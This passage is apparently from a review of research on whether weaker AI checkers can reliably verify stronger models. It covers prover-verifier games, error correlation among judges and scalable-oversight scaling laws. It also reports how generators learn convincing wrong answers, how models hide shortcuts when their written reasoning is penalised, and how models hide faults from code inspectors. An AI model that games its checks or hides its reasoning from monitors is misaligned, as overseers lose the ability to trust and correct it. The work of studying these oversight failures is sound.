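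2. The generator trains against this checker in both roles. If a solution scores above the average for its group, the generator gains the difference when the solution suits the role and loses it otherwise. A solution with a below-average score brings a fixed penalty.
3. Training stops once the sneaky role's wrong solutions score as highly as the helpful role's right ones.
4. The new solutions go into the mix for the next round, and both models return to their starting state.

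The fixed penalty seems to matter. When Kirchner and colleagues gave more weight to whether a solution suited its role than to whether it was convincing, the checker didn't become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the two roles quickly settled into different styles, which let the checker tell them apart without learning anything about correctness.

They call a generator *checkable* if it meets two conditions, which correspond to completeness and soundness. Write h(x) for its helpful solution to problem x, and let v be 1 if the checker accepts a solution and 0 if it rejects it. Then

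completeness: for every x, h(x) is correct and v(x, h(x)) = 1

soundness: for every x and every generator s from the same family of models, if s(x) is wrong, then v(x, s(x)) = 0

Kirchner and colleagues proved that these conditions can hold if and only if the game has an equilibrium in which the checker commits to a strategy and the generator then makes its best reply. The proof assumes that the generator can be any function from problems to solutions. It doesn't show that real training will reach the equilibrium, so the experiments tested only how well a checker resisted a limited set of attacks.

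The checkers did become more resistant, as the sneaky role needed more training to succeed in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate generators purely to attack the checkers, using three rewards. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a checker with a hundredth of the generator's training compute. A checker with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4.

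The game had trained the generator to satisfy a small model, but human reviewers benefited too. Over the rounds, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, and by the end they did as well as they had with the original generator's solutions. They became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

Training for legibility lowered accuracy, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the helpful generator's accuracy as 60%, compared with 80% for a generator trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues think their own comparison may overstate the loss, because the generator had to solve each problem and explain it clearly in the same text.

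The experiments also suggest that a wider capability gap isn't always worse. The game worked with checkers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the generator's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the generator's solutions ended up both weak and hard to follow. A checker as large as the generator also did badly. It didn't become more robust, and the generator's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out badly chosen settings as the cause, but they suspect that a generator can more easily predict the mistakes of a checker that resembles it. If they are right, a moderate gap helps in this kind of training.

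Another experiment tested the sceptics' argument almost directly by rewarding the generator only for the checker's score. Each round ran until fewer than 20% of the generator's training answers were right, and the next checker was then trained on the results. This retraining generally delayed the collapse in accuracy in later rounds, and with some sizes of checker the collapse eventually stopped happening within 8,000 steps. Retraining didn't measurably help human readers, although that evidence also comes from a flawed pilot.

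Retraining depends on knowing which solutions are wrong. Kirchner and colleagues had the correct answer to every problem, and the problems were easy and came from a single collection. They hope that a generator trained to be legible on questions with known answers will stay legible on questions without them, but they didn't test this.

### A separate model to write the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model find the answer and another explain it. Kim and Lee built a version of this. They trained a solver only to get answers right and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's solutions in a form the checker could follow. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. In its sneaky role, it received the correct answer and had to argue for a different one.

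Kim and Lee's definition of completeness still requires the checker to accept correct solutions, but it no longer requires the solver to be correct every time. This is more realistic, since a system can get some problems wrong and still produce work that is easy to check.

The solver was right on 57.0% of 1,024 school maths problems, and its solutions were right 56.9% of the time after translation. Kim and Lee's own version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%. This comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage, because the generator in their version of the ordinary game could not reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have caused part of the loss in accuracy.

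The match between 57.0% and 56.9% is also less impressive than it looks, because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time and so could hardly have changed the accuracy. There is little evidence on the more important question of whether the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee report that the translations became shorter and better structured, and that the sneaky role needed more training to succeed in the second round than in the first, but they didn't ask any people to check the translations. The models were also small and old by 2026, with 7 billion parameters for the solver and translator and 1.5 billion for the checker.

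The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and a faithful translator has to keep those wrong answers. During training, Kim and Lee discouraged the translator from making wrong answers convincing, which again required an answer key. The method gives the translator no way to identify wrong answers to questions that have no key.

A translated solution needn't resemble the reasoning that produced the answer. This does no harm in mathematics, where the validity of an argument doesn't depend on how the solver reached the conclusion. But it would be a serious limitation for a checker meant to determine why a model did something, or whether it had taken a shortcut.

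### Penalising what a model writes

To catch shortcuts, developers often monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. A much weaker model can do this checking. Kirchner and colleagues warned that training pressure on this reasoning could teach a model to hide its intentions, which is another reason to leave the explanation to a separate translator.

At OpenAI, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) tested this view in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They penalised a model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but learned to hide its intentions from the monitor.

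Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a similar effect in a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that counted mentions would have shown a large improvement in behaviour, when much of the change was in what the model wrote down.

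Yudkowsky had described this problem in *AGI Ruin*, writing that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly bad ones that are harder to detect. Baker and colleagues advise developers not to put strong training pressure on written reasoning, and Google gives its accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write there. Developers can still read the reasoning and act on what they find, but it becomes much less useful if they reward the model for reasoning that looks innocent.

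### Checks in training and checks on finished outputs

All this evidence comes from generators trained against a checker, a group of people or a penalty. It doesn't show that a generator will exploit a checker it has never trained against. In the primes problem, for example, Qwen2.5-72B missed an ordinary mistake by GPT-4o, which hadn't learned to fool it. In a case like this, a false acceptance rate measured on the generator's own mistakes should stay roughly the same as long as the generator and the questions don't change.

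That is an advantage for checks on finished outputs, but a developer can lose it without noticing. Picking the best-scoring answer out of 1,000 selects for answers that pass the check, even if nobody trains the generator. Writing 20 versions of a prompt and keeping the one whose answers pass most often does the same. And if a company trains its next model on the accepted answers, as many do with filtered data, the output check has become a training signal.

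Switching to a new checker isn't guaranteed to solve this either. Most chat models have already been trained on human approval, and the result from Wen, Zhong and colleagues suggests that this can make their mistakes harder for people to spot. A checker that judges by the same features as those people may accept the same mistakes, even if the generator was never trained against it.

A generator that was never trained against a check might also try to pass it by working out what the checker is likely to miss. The sneaky role shows that a model can learn to write convincing wrong solutions when rewarded for it, but not how often a capable model would do so unprompted. A false acceptance rate measured on unintentional mistakes can't answer that question, because it doesn't cover deliberate ones.

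The two uses also need different tests. For a check on finished outputs, the developer can measure the false acceptance rate once for each version of the generator. During training the generator keeps changing, so the developer has to keep measuring. Huang and colleagues caught the failure because GPT-4o marked samples throughout the run without affecting the rewards. If they had added GPT-4o's marks to the reward, the generator could have started learning to satisfy GPT-4o as well.

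## Whether weaker checkers keep up as generators improve

A checker's false acceptance rate measured on one generator may not hold for a better one. Even if nobody has trained the new generator to get past the checker, it will make different mistakes, and the checker may miss more of them.

Zhou and colleagues, who recorded GPT-4o's mistake on the primes problem, tested whether weaker checkers keep up as generators improve. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered questions and judged answers from all 15 models. The test had 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 questions about reasoning in ordinary language. The checkers had no answer key, tools, debate or formal proofs. A solution counted as right if its final answer was right, so the results don't show whether checkers can spot bad reasoning that leads to a right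 answer.

### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

Most checkers accepted more than 70% of right answers whichever model wrote them, and this share rose slightly with stronger generators. The share of wrong answers they rejected changed much more. On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, so its false acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83%. Even if it accepted every right answer, its multiplier in the odds rule would be about 3.1 for the weaker generator and 1.2 for the stronger one.

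Nearly all the checkers showed this pattern in all three subjects. The Qwen figure may be an extreme case, since the two models come from one family and may share errors. Strong generators fail mostly on hard problems, which could skew the comparison in their favor. Zhou and colleagues reduced this effect by comparing rejection rates only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once.

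Their explanation is that weak generators often contradict themselves or get basic arithmetic wrong, which a checker can notice without solving the problem. A strong generator is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, as GPT-4o did with the primes. When they had another model search the wrong solutions for surface errors, it found fewer in those from stronger generators.

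This raises the false acceptance rate, as in the following invented example. Suppose a generator gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong, with 100 clumsy mistakes and 100 coherent ones. The checker accepts 10% of the clumsy mistakes and 90% of the coherent ones, so it accepts 100 of the 200. A better generator makes only 10 clumsy mistakes and 50 coherent ones. The same checker now accepts 46 of the 60, so its false acceptance rate rises from 50% to 77%.

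Users are still better off, since 46 wrong answers get through instead of 100. But the improvement comes from the generator, and the check now catches only 14 mistakes, down from 100. Han draws on Zhou and colleagues' result and models this by giving each mistake its own chance of being accepted, instead of giving the checker a single rate.

### When a better checker helps

Problem difficulty, which Zhou and colleagues measured by how often the 15 models solved a problem on average, had a different effect. Checkers accepted more right answers as problems got easier, but their ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend. The main reason seems to be that checkers often solve the problem themselves and reject a right answer that differs from their own. On hard problems, a weak checker therefore rejects right answers as well as missing mistakes.

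Models that solved more problems were generally better checkers too, but how much better depended on difficulty:

- **On problems of medium difficulty,** which the models solved 40–50% of the time, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the checker's own ability.
- **On hard problems,** solved 10–30% of the time, it levelled off at about 65% in maths and hardly rose at all in the other subjects.
- **On easy problems,** solved 80–90% of the time, it rose steadily until the checker could solve about 90% of problems itself, and then much faster.

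A developer can't assume that a stronger checker will fix a weak check. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as filters for the 64 answers each generator gave to a problem. The two checkers' results were closest on very easy problems, on very hard ones and with strong generators, but neither checker helped much in these cases, with gains of at most about 10 percentage points.

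Filtering helped most when the generator was weak or of moderate strength. On a set of fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-9B started 10.3 points behind Gemma2-27B, but the gap fell to 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. Across whole subjects, filtering usually closed 30–50% of such gaps. These results support using a strong checker with a weaker generator, which is the reverse of using a weak checker on a strong generator.

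### A check that adds half a point

Suppose a generator is right 95% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. The odds before the check are 19 to 1, so

odds after acceptance = 19 × (0.9 ÷ 0.8) = 21.4

Of 1,000 answers, 950 are right and 50 are wrong. The checker rejects 10 of the wrong answers and 95 of the right ones. Of the answers it accepts, 95.5% are right, up from 95% without the check. A person reviewing the rejected answers would find nothing wrong with about nine out of ten.

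But a small gain in points doesn't always mean that the checker is bad. The checker that raised accuracy from 80% to 90% in the earlier example would raise it from 95% to only 97.7%, yet it cuts the error rate by at least half in both cases. The checker in the half-point example cuts it by only about a tenth. Some of the decline in gains that Zhou and colleagues found with strong generators must therefore come from having fewer errors left to remove. That can't explain the fall in the share of wrong answers rejected.

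### Checking frontier mathematics step by step

Zhou and colleagues' generators were modest even for 2025. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used three of that year's strongest models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, to generate 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, most of which asked for a proof or another open-ended answer. Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps and judged 780 to be wrong, including any step that relied on an earlier mistake. Pandit and colleagues then asked 29 models to mark the same steps.

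The weakest checkers accepted nearly every step. The published averages imply that Llama-3.3-70B accepted about 98% of correct steps and 90% of wrong ones, so its approval multiplied the odds that a step was correct by only 1.1. The best checker, GPT-5, had a balanced accuracy of 86.5%. Among the others, size did not reliably predict accuracy. The small open model gpt-oss-20B reached 75%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 71% and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B at 56%.

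Weak checkers did poorly partly because they reasoned too briefly. Both gpt-oss models did much better when Pandit and colleagues let them reason at length before giving a verdict. A majority vote over as many as 16 quick verdicts from gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference.

Many of the missed errors were claims with too little support. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere. The human markers objected, but Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open checker, accepted the step. A checker that tried a second point would probably have found the problem.

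All three generators also served as checkers. Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes were the easiest for them to catch, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding, since it was the weakest generator. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes were the hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 produced more fully correct solutions. How hard a mistake is to catch must therefore depend on more than the generator's overall strength.

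Pandit and colleagues suggest that a checker may not need to be as powerful as the generator. When each of the three generators marked its own solutions, it usually marked a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a model that accepted every step would get the same score for marking as for writing. To score higher, a model only has to catch more wrong steps than the number of right steps it rejects. The comparison also doesn't involve a weaker model, since each generator marked its own work.

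### Solving and checking can come apart

Newer models still accept many bad proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could check 888 machine-written proofs that mathematicians had marked. The table shows how five of the models did as checkers and what share of a separate set of undergraduate problems each could prove.

| Checker | Problems it could prove | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Multiplier |
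|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 64.5% | 78.9% | 26.7% | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 96.4% | 62.1% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 78.1% | 29.4% | 2.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5% | 82.5% | 33.1% | 2.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 95.2% | 61.3% | 1.6 |

Claude Opus 4.8 proved nearly three times as many problems as gpt-oss-120b, but its acceptance of a proof was no stronger evidence that the proof was correct. GLM-5.2 was a weaker prover than Opus 4.8 but a much more useful checker, so a developer who chose a checker by its mathematical ability could easily pick the wrong one.

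These rates would probably be better on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues chose plausible proofs on which a smaller model had given inconsistent verdicts across readings. However, a correct verdict could rest on a bad reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55.1% for reasons that matched the experts' marking. This matters if the generator will revise its work in response to the objection.

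Small checkers look better in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026). On olympiad-level proofs, average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the small open model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a fairly small gap given the difference in size.

But almost all of the difference was in the false acceptance rate. On average, the small models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the frontier models did, while the rates of wrongly rejecting good proofs differed by only about one point. Suppose a frontier checker accepts 90% of valid proofs and 15% of flawed ones, which gives it a multiplier of 6. If a small checker accepts 13.3 points more of the flawed proofs, its multiplier is about 3.2. Balanced accuracy falls by less than 7 points, but the multiplier for an acceptance falls by almost half.

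The small models were also less consistent when they judged the same proof three times. The proofs came from collections published in 2025, so some of these checkers were probably newer than the generators. The capability gap may therefore have been smaller than the choice of models suggests.

Naik and colleagues examined two flawed proofs that gpt-oss-120b had accepted. In one, the checker repeated the faulty reasoning. In the other, it supplied a missing argument and then accepted the proof as if the argument had been there. They found both behaviors in all the models. The second could help explain why a strong prover like Claude Opus 4.8 accepts so many invalid proofs, since a model that can easily fill a gap may not treat it as a gap.

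*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a benchmark for the quality of proofs, tried three cheaper models as checkers, including gpt-oss-120b, and rejected them because they were either too inaccurate or noticeably biased towards the work of certain generators. That bias would be a particular problem for a developer who used the same checker to compare a new generator with the old one.

### When the size of the gap doesn't matter

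Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured error detection without asking the checker for a verdict. The checker reads the generator's answer once, and a program records how likely the checker would have been to write each token itself. The score, called cross-model perplexity, is

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the answer's tokens)

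If the checker gives a one-token answer a probability of 50%, the score is 2. If the probability is 1%, the score is 100. A high score means the checker gave the answer a low probability, which may be a sign that the answer is wrong.

They tested this with seven small models of up to 8 billion parameters, in pairs where the checker was at least as accurate as the generator. They judged the score by the chance that it is higher for a random wrong answer than for a random right one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, this chance averaged 0.73, against 0.59 for a measure of the generator's own uncertainty.

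On MMLU, the capability gap had almost no correlation with this result (+0.12), and the best pair was two 7-billion-parameter models from different families, OLMo and Qwen. On TriviaQA, where models answer general knowledge questions in their own words, the correlation was +0.63, so checkers with a bigger lead over the generator tended to do better. On school maths problems there was no significant trend.

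Gorbett and Jana attribute the difference to the kind of error. On multiple-choice questions, models from different families are often confident in different wrong options. A checker of similar ability can therefore assign a low probability to the generator's wrong answer simply because it wouldn't have made the same mistake. In open-ended trivia, the generator is often wrong because it lacks a fact. A checker of similar ability may lack the same fact, so it has no basis for assigning the wrong answer a lower probability than the right one.

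This is plausible, but a correlation from only 13 pairs of models is very uncertain. The MMLU results are compatible with a true correlation as high as the one on TriviaQA. They also don't show that the checker's ability is unimportant. The average detection score was 0.79 when the checker was Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 72% of the MMLU questions correctly, but 0.57, little better than guessing, when it was one of the two tiny models that answered just over 40% correctly. The gap in ability between checker and generator is a poor predictor partly because a weak checker can still be much better than an even weaker generator.

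The study also didn't test a checker weaker than its generator, which is the case that matters most here. When the two were almost equal, the checker could do worse than a coin toss. Qwen2.5-7B was only one point more accurate than Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, and its surprise at Mistral's answers scored 0.42 as a guide to whether they were correct.

### Proving programs correct and finding faults

Accepting a correct program and rejecting a faulty one may require different abilities, since one failing input is enough to refute a program. Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, compared the two tasks using 103 correct Python programs and 103 faulty ones. The models translated each program into Dafny, a language with an automatic proof checker, and then tried to prove either that the program met its specification or that it failed on some input. They could also give up. Dafny checked every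 proof, so these models had more help than a model judging alone.

| Model | Correct programs proved | Faulty programs wrongly proved | Faulty programs refuted | Correct programs wrongly refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72 | 5 | 47 | 6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 56 | 38 | 34 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 12 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 | 2 | 7 | 0 |

(The refutation results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 leave out three programs that it didn't finish.)

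Lahiri concludes that weaker models lose more ability to prove programs correct than to refute faulty ones. Most of the evidence for this comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which proved 31 fewer correct programs than GPT-5.6 Sol but refuted only 8 fewer faulty ones. The other two models also lost more proofs than refutations by number, but not by proportion. GPT-5-mini kept 78% of GPT-5.6 Sol's proofs and 72% of its refutations, and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept about 15% of each.

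GPT-5-mini "proved" 38 faulty programs correct, so its proofs were barely better evidence than its guesses would have been. Dafny accepted each proof, but like Lean, it can't detect when a model has mistranslated the program or added an assumption that rules out the bug. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 39 of its 41 refutations and 41 of its 53 proofs, so a developer could reasonably act on its refutations while treating its proofs with caution.

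Lahiri also had GPT-5.6 Sol judge the programs by reading them. This time the judge was too strict, accepting only 47 of the 103 correct programs and 2 of the 103 faulty ones, so lone judges don't always accept too much. The programs were short, with a median of seven lines, and a judge that thinks of an unusual input can easily find a reason to object. Lahiri treats this as a poor result because the judge was wrong on 58 of the 206 programs. But by the odds rule, the judge's acceptance multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 23.5, compared with 14.4 for one of the same model's Dafny proofs.

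The study compares weaker models only in the version with Dafny. Its faulty programs came from an older collection of wrong solutions to small exercises, so it shows how checkers differ on a fixed set of bugs, but not how they would handle bugs from a stronger generator.

### Predicting success from ratings

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight would change as the capability gap widened. They had models play games in which one side oversees and the other tries to get past it. As in chess, results determine ratings, but each model gets two for each game, one for each role. The ratings are related to the results by

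chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

In the debate game, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge picks a winner. Judges with higher general ratings were better at picking the right side, but debaters' ratings in the game hardly changed with their general ratings. A wide gap between debaters and judge was therefore a problem mainly because the judge was weak, not because stronger debaters were more persuasive.

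Engels and colleagues fitted curves to these results and estimated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time with a gap of 400 points in general rating. A judge choosing at random would succeed 50% of the time. The estimates for the other three games were between 9.4% and 13.5%, but a random player would almost never win those games. All four estimates fall further as the gap widens.

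The success rates for a 400-point gap are extrapolated from the curves rather than measured, because the models' general ratings ran only from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points. The rates also allow for a chain of overseers, in which a weak model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. Engels and colleagues chose the number of links that gave the best chance of every link succeeding, so the 51.7% is an estimate for the best chain and may differ from the accuracy of a single judge.

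Another game from Engels and colleagues is closer to ordinary checking. One model hid a fault in a program so that the program gave the wrong output on a chosen input, and another model inspected the code. More capable models were better at making faults that worked, but their working faults were no harder to detect, which goes against Zhou and colleagues' finding. Hiding a fault deliberately may differ from making a subtle mistake by accident. Engels and colleagues also note that many of the hidden faults would have been obvious to a person.

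### What is unknown about the models of late 2026

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026 as generators or checkers. Engels and colleagues' strongest models were versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Zhou and colleagues' main experiments used models up to GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, and they confirmed the trends with the larger Qwen3-235B. Gorbett and Jana used small models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 era. Kong and colleagues and Lahiri included checkers from 2026, but neither study measured how the false acceptance rate changes from older generators to newer ones.

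Small checkers are improving. For example, gpt-oss-20B beat older models more than three times its size. But generators are improving too, and their remaining mistakes may be subtler. Zhou and colleagues mostly show what happens when the generator improves and the checker doesn't. To find out whether checkers keep pace, researchers would have to pair the best generator from each model generation with a small checker from the same generation and see whether the multiplier falls over time.

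Measuring a checker's false acceptance rate gets harder as generators improve, because the rate has to come from the generator's own mistakes. If a generator is right 99% of the time, researchers need to mark about 10,000 answers to collect 100 wrong ones, and a rate based on 100 mistakes could still be off by about 10 percentage points in either direction. Marking takes only computing time when there is an answer key, but experts have to mark proofs. The *Hard2Verify* team needed about two and a half hours per solution, and at that pace 10,000 solutions would take 25,000 hours. Researchers could find mistakes faster by choosing harder problems, but the rate might not apply to the easier problems that make up most of a system's work.

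## Whether the two models make the same mistakes

A checker almost as capable as the generator can still miss most of the generator's mistakes if the two models tend to give the same wrong answers to the same questions. Their agreement is then poor evidence that an answer is right. Researchers have measured shared errors in several ways since 2025, but mostly between models of similar ability, so their results apply only partly to a weak checker and a strong generator.

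### Why raw agreement misleads

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), researchers planted errors in scientific papers, and three models from different companies judged whether AI-written reviews had caught them. All three judges agreed on 91.6% of verdicts. Three independent judges would agree that often if each was right about 97% of the time. But three judges that were each right only 70% of the time could agree just as often if they nearly always made the same mistakes.

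Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this by asking how often two models would agree if they had the same accuracy but independent errors. Two such models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions, so most of their agreement says nothing about their mistakes. The corrected measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), is

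CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The score is 1 if the models always agree, 0 if they agree as often as independent models would, and negative if they agree less often than that.

On questions with four options, two independent models with 90% accuracy should agree 81.3% of the time, including a few cases where both happen to pick the same wrong option. If they agree on 84%, CAPA is 0.14. Two independent models with 50% accuracy should agree on 33.3%. If they agree on 60%, CAPA is 0.40. The second pair's mistakes are much more alike, even though the pair agrees much less often overall.

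Unlike an earlier measure for image classifiers, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top choice. If one model gives two options 51% and 49%, and another gives them 49% and 51%, their top choices differ but their probabilities are nearly the same.

### More capable models and more similar errors

Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Leaving out pairs from the same developer makes it less likely that this trend comes from a company training one of its models on another's output, but the researchers don't know the actual cause. The trend was stronger among models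 trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggests that switching to a different architecture, Mamba, may not make mistakes much more varied.

They also tested whether a judge is more lenient toward a model that makes similar errors. Nine models judged written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%).

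Every judge tended to give higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like its own. This correlation remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged, so it doesn't seem to arise only because good models resemble good judges. After that adjustment, it was between 0.60 and 0.65 for judges with up to 27 billion parameters, and between 0.35 and 0.45 for larger ones. Smaller judges therefore seem more prone to this bias, which is a drawback of using a small checker. The study shows only a correlation, because nobody knows how to make a model's errors less like a judge's without also changing the model's ability.

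### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used a simpler measure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. Their data covered more than 350 models.

On HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, whereas random choice would give 13%.

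A shared developer or architecture explains only part of this. On the Hugging Face data, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and models with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. But pairs with neither in common still agreed about 40% of the time. After allowing for the other factors, Kim and colleagues found that models of similar size also made more similar errors, as did more accurate models. So a developer who picks a checker from another company should expect fewer shared errors, but still a substantial number.

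Multiple-choice questions force models to choose from the same short list of answers, which might exaggerate their similarity. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) avoids this by using Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity. Fifteen small models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of outliers. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families.

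Averaging the estimates of 15 models hardly reduced their systematic errors on three of the four sets of questions. If those errors had been independent, averaging would have cut them by a factor of nearly four. Asking a different model still helped more than asking the same model again. The errors in two answers from one model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two different models.

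### Eight AI reviewers and three human ones

Scientific conferences rely on several reviewers to catch different weaknesses in a paper. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (December 2026), Mueller and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers can do the same. They had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025. They then compared the results with the human record at four stages: the independent reviews, the authors' reply, the reviewers' discussion and the decision by the area chair, who weighs the reviews.

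Individually the models did well, agreeing with human reviewers about as closely as human reviewers agreed with each other. But a panel of all eight scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of people. A standard formula shows why this matters so much. If a single reviewer's errors have a variance of 1, and any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of ρ, then

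error variance of the average of n reviewers = ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n

Suppose ρ is 0.10 for people and 0.35 for models. Averaging eight models gives an error variance of 0.43, slightly worse than the 0.40 for three people. Adding more models can't bring it below 0.35, while averaging four people gives 0.33.

The panel of models also missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, even with all eight reviews combined.

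Letting the models read each other's reviews didn't correct their shared errors. Their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). In a separate experiment, nine models acted as area chairs. All nine disagreed with the conference's real decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. Part of that difference is expected, because the conference based its decisions on those same human reviews.

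Mueller and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models, prompts that pointed out missed weaknesses, and measures to discourage conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores, though some may have done one without the other.

The study defines error as a departure from what human reviewers thought. If all eight models recognised a good paper that the human reviewers had underrated, the study would count that as a shared error. Newsroom America points out that the main measure of missed weaknesses also gives the models no credit for problems that only they noticed. The result is strong evidence that AI reviewers resemble each other more than people do, but weaker evidence that they are wrong whenever they differ from people.

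### Evidence that models catch different errors

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 known errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71 and the worst 30. The systems, which included frontier models and two commercial tools, together caught 93. The others therefore found 22 of the 29 errors that the best one missed, which suggests that the systems do not all share the same blind spots.

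The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. A combined list of objections gains from any reviewer that notices something new, while averaging scores removes only the errors that reviewers don't share. The kind of problem may also matter, since all seven errors that no system caught were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Human reviewers often complain about what a paper leaves out, such as a missing experiment, so difficulty spotting omissions could account for some of the weaknesses that the eight-model panel missed. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, though, and a pooled list includes every system's false alarms.

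Models also seem to make different mistakes when each judgment is narrow. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 18 models judge 2,458 cases. Each case paired a piece of AI work with one requirement from a rubric (a list of things a good answer should do), and people had already decided whether the work met it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest balanced accuracy on research reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 had the highest on coding tasks, at 89.4%.

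The results for separate kinds of requirement put a ceiling on how many errors some models can share. On requirements about logic in research reports, GPT-5.4's balanced error rate was 13.6% and Gemini's was 4.3%. Even if GPT-5.4 had also made every one of Gemini's mistakes, these would amount to only about a third of its own. The cheaper model in a family sometimes did better than the more expensive one. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 86.7% on whether a coding agent had done what was asked, compared with 81.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, although Pro was better at coding requirements overall. (Some of that gap may be chance.)

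Peng and colleagues had removed requirements that depended on taste or on missing information, and the coding records averaged about 49,000 tokens. Many of the remaining mistakes may therefore have been lapses, such as overlooking one step in a long record. Two models are less likely to share a lapse than a misconception. The models were also judging a third party's work. The results support using two checkers where one might overlook something, but they don't show how often a checker shares the generator's errors.

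### When a model checks its own answers

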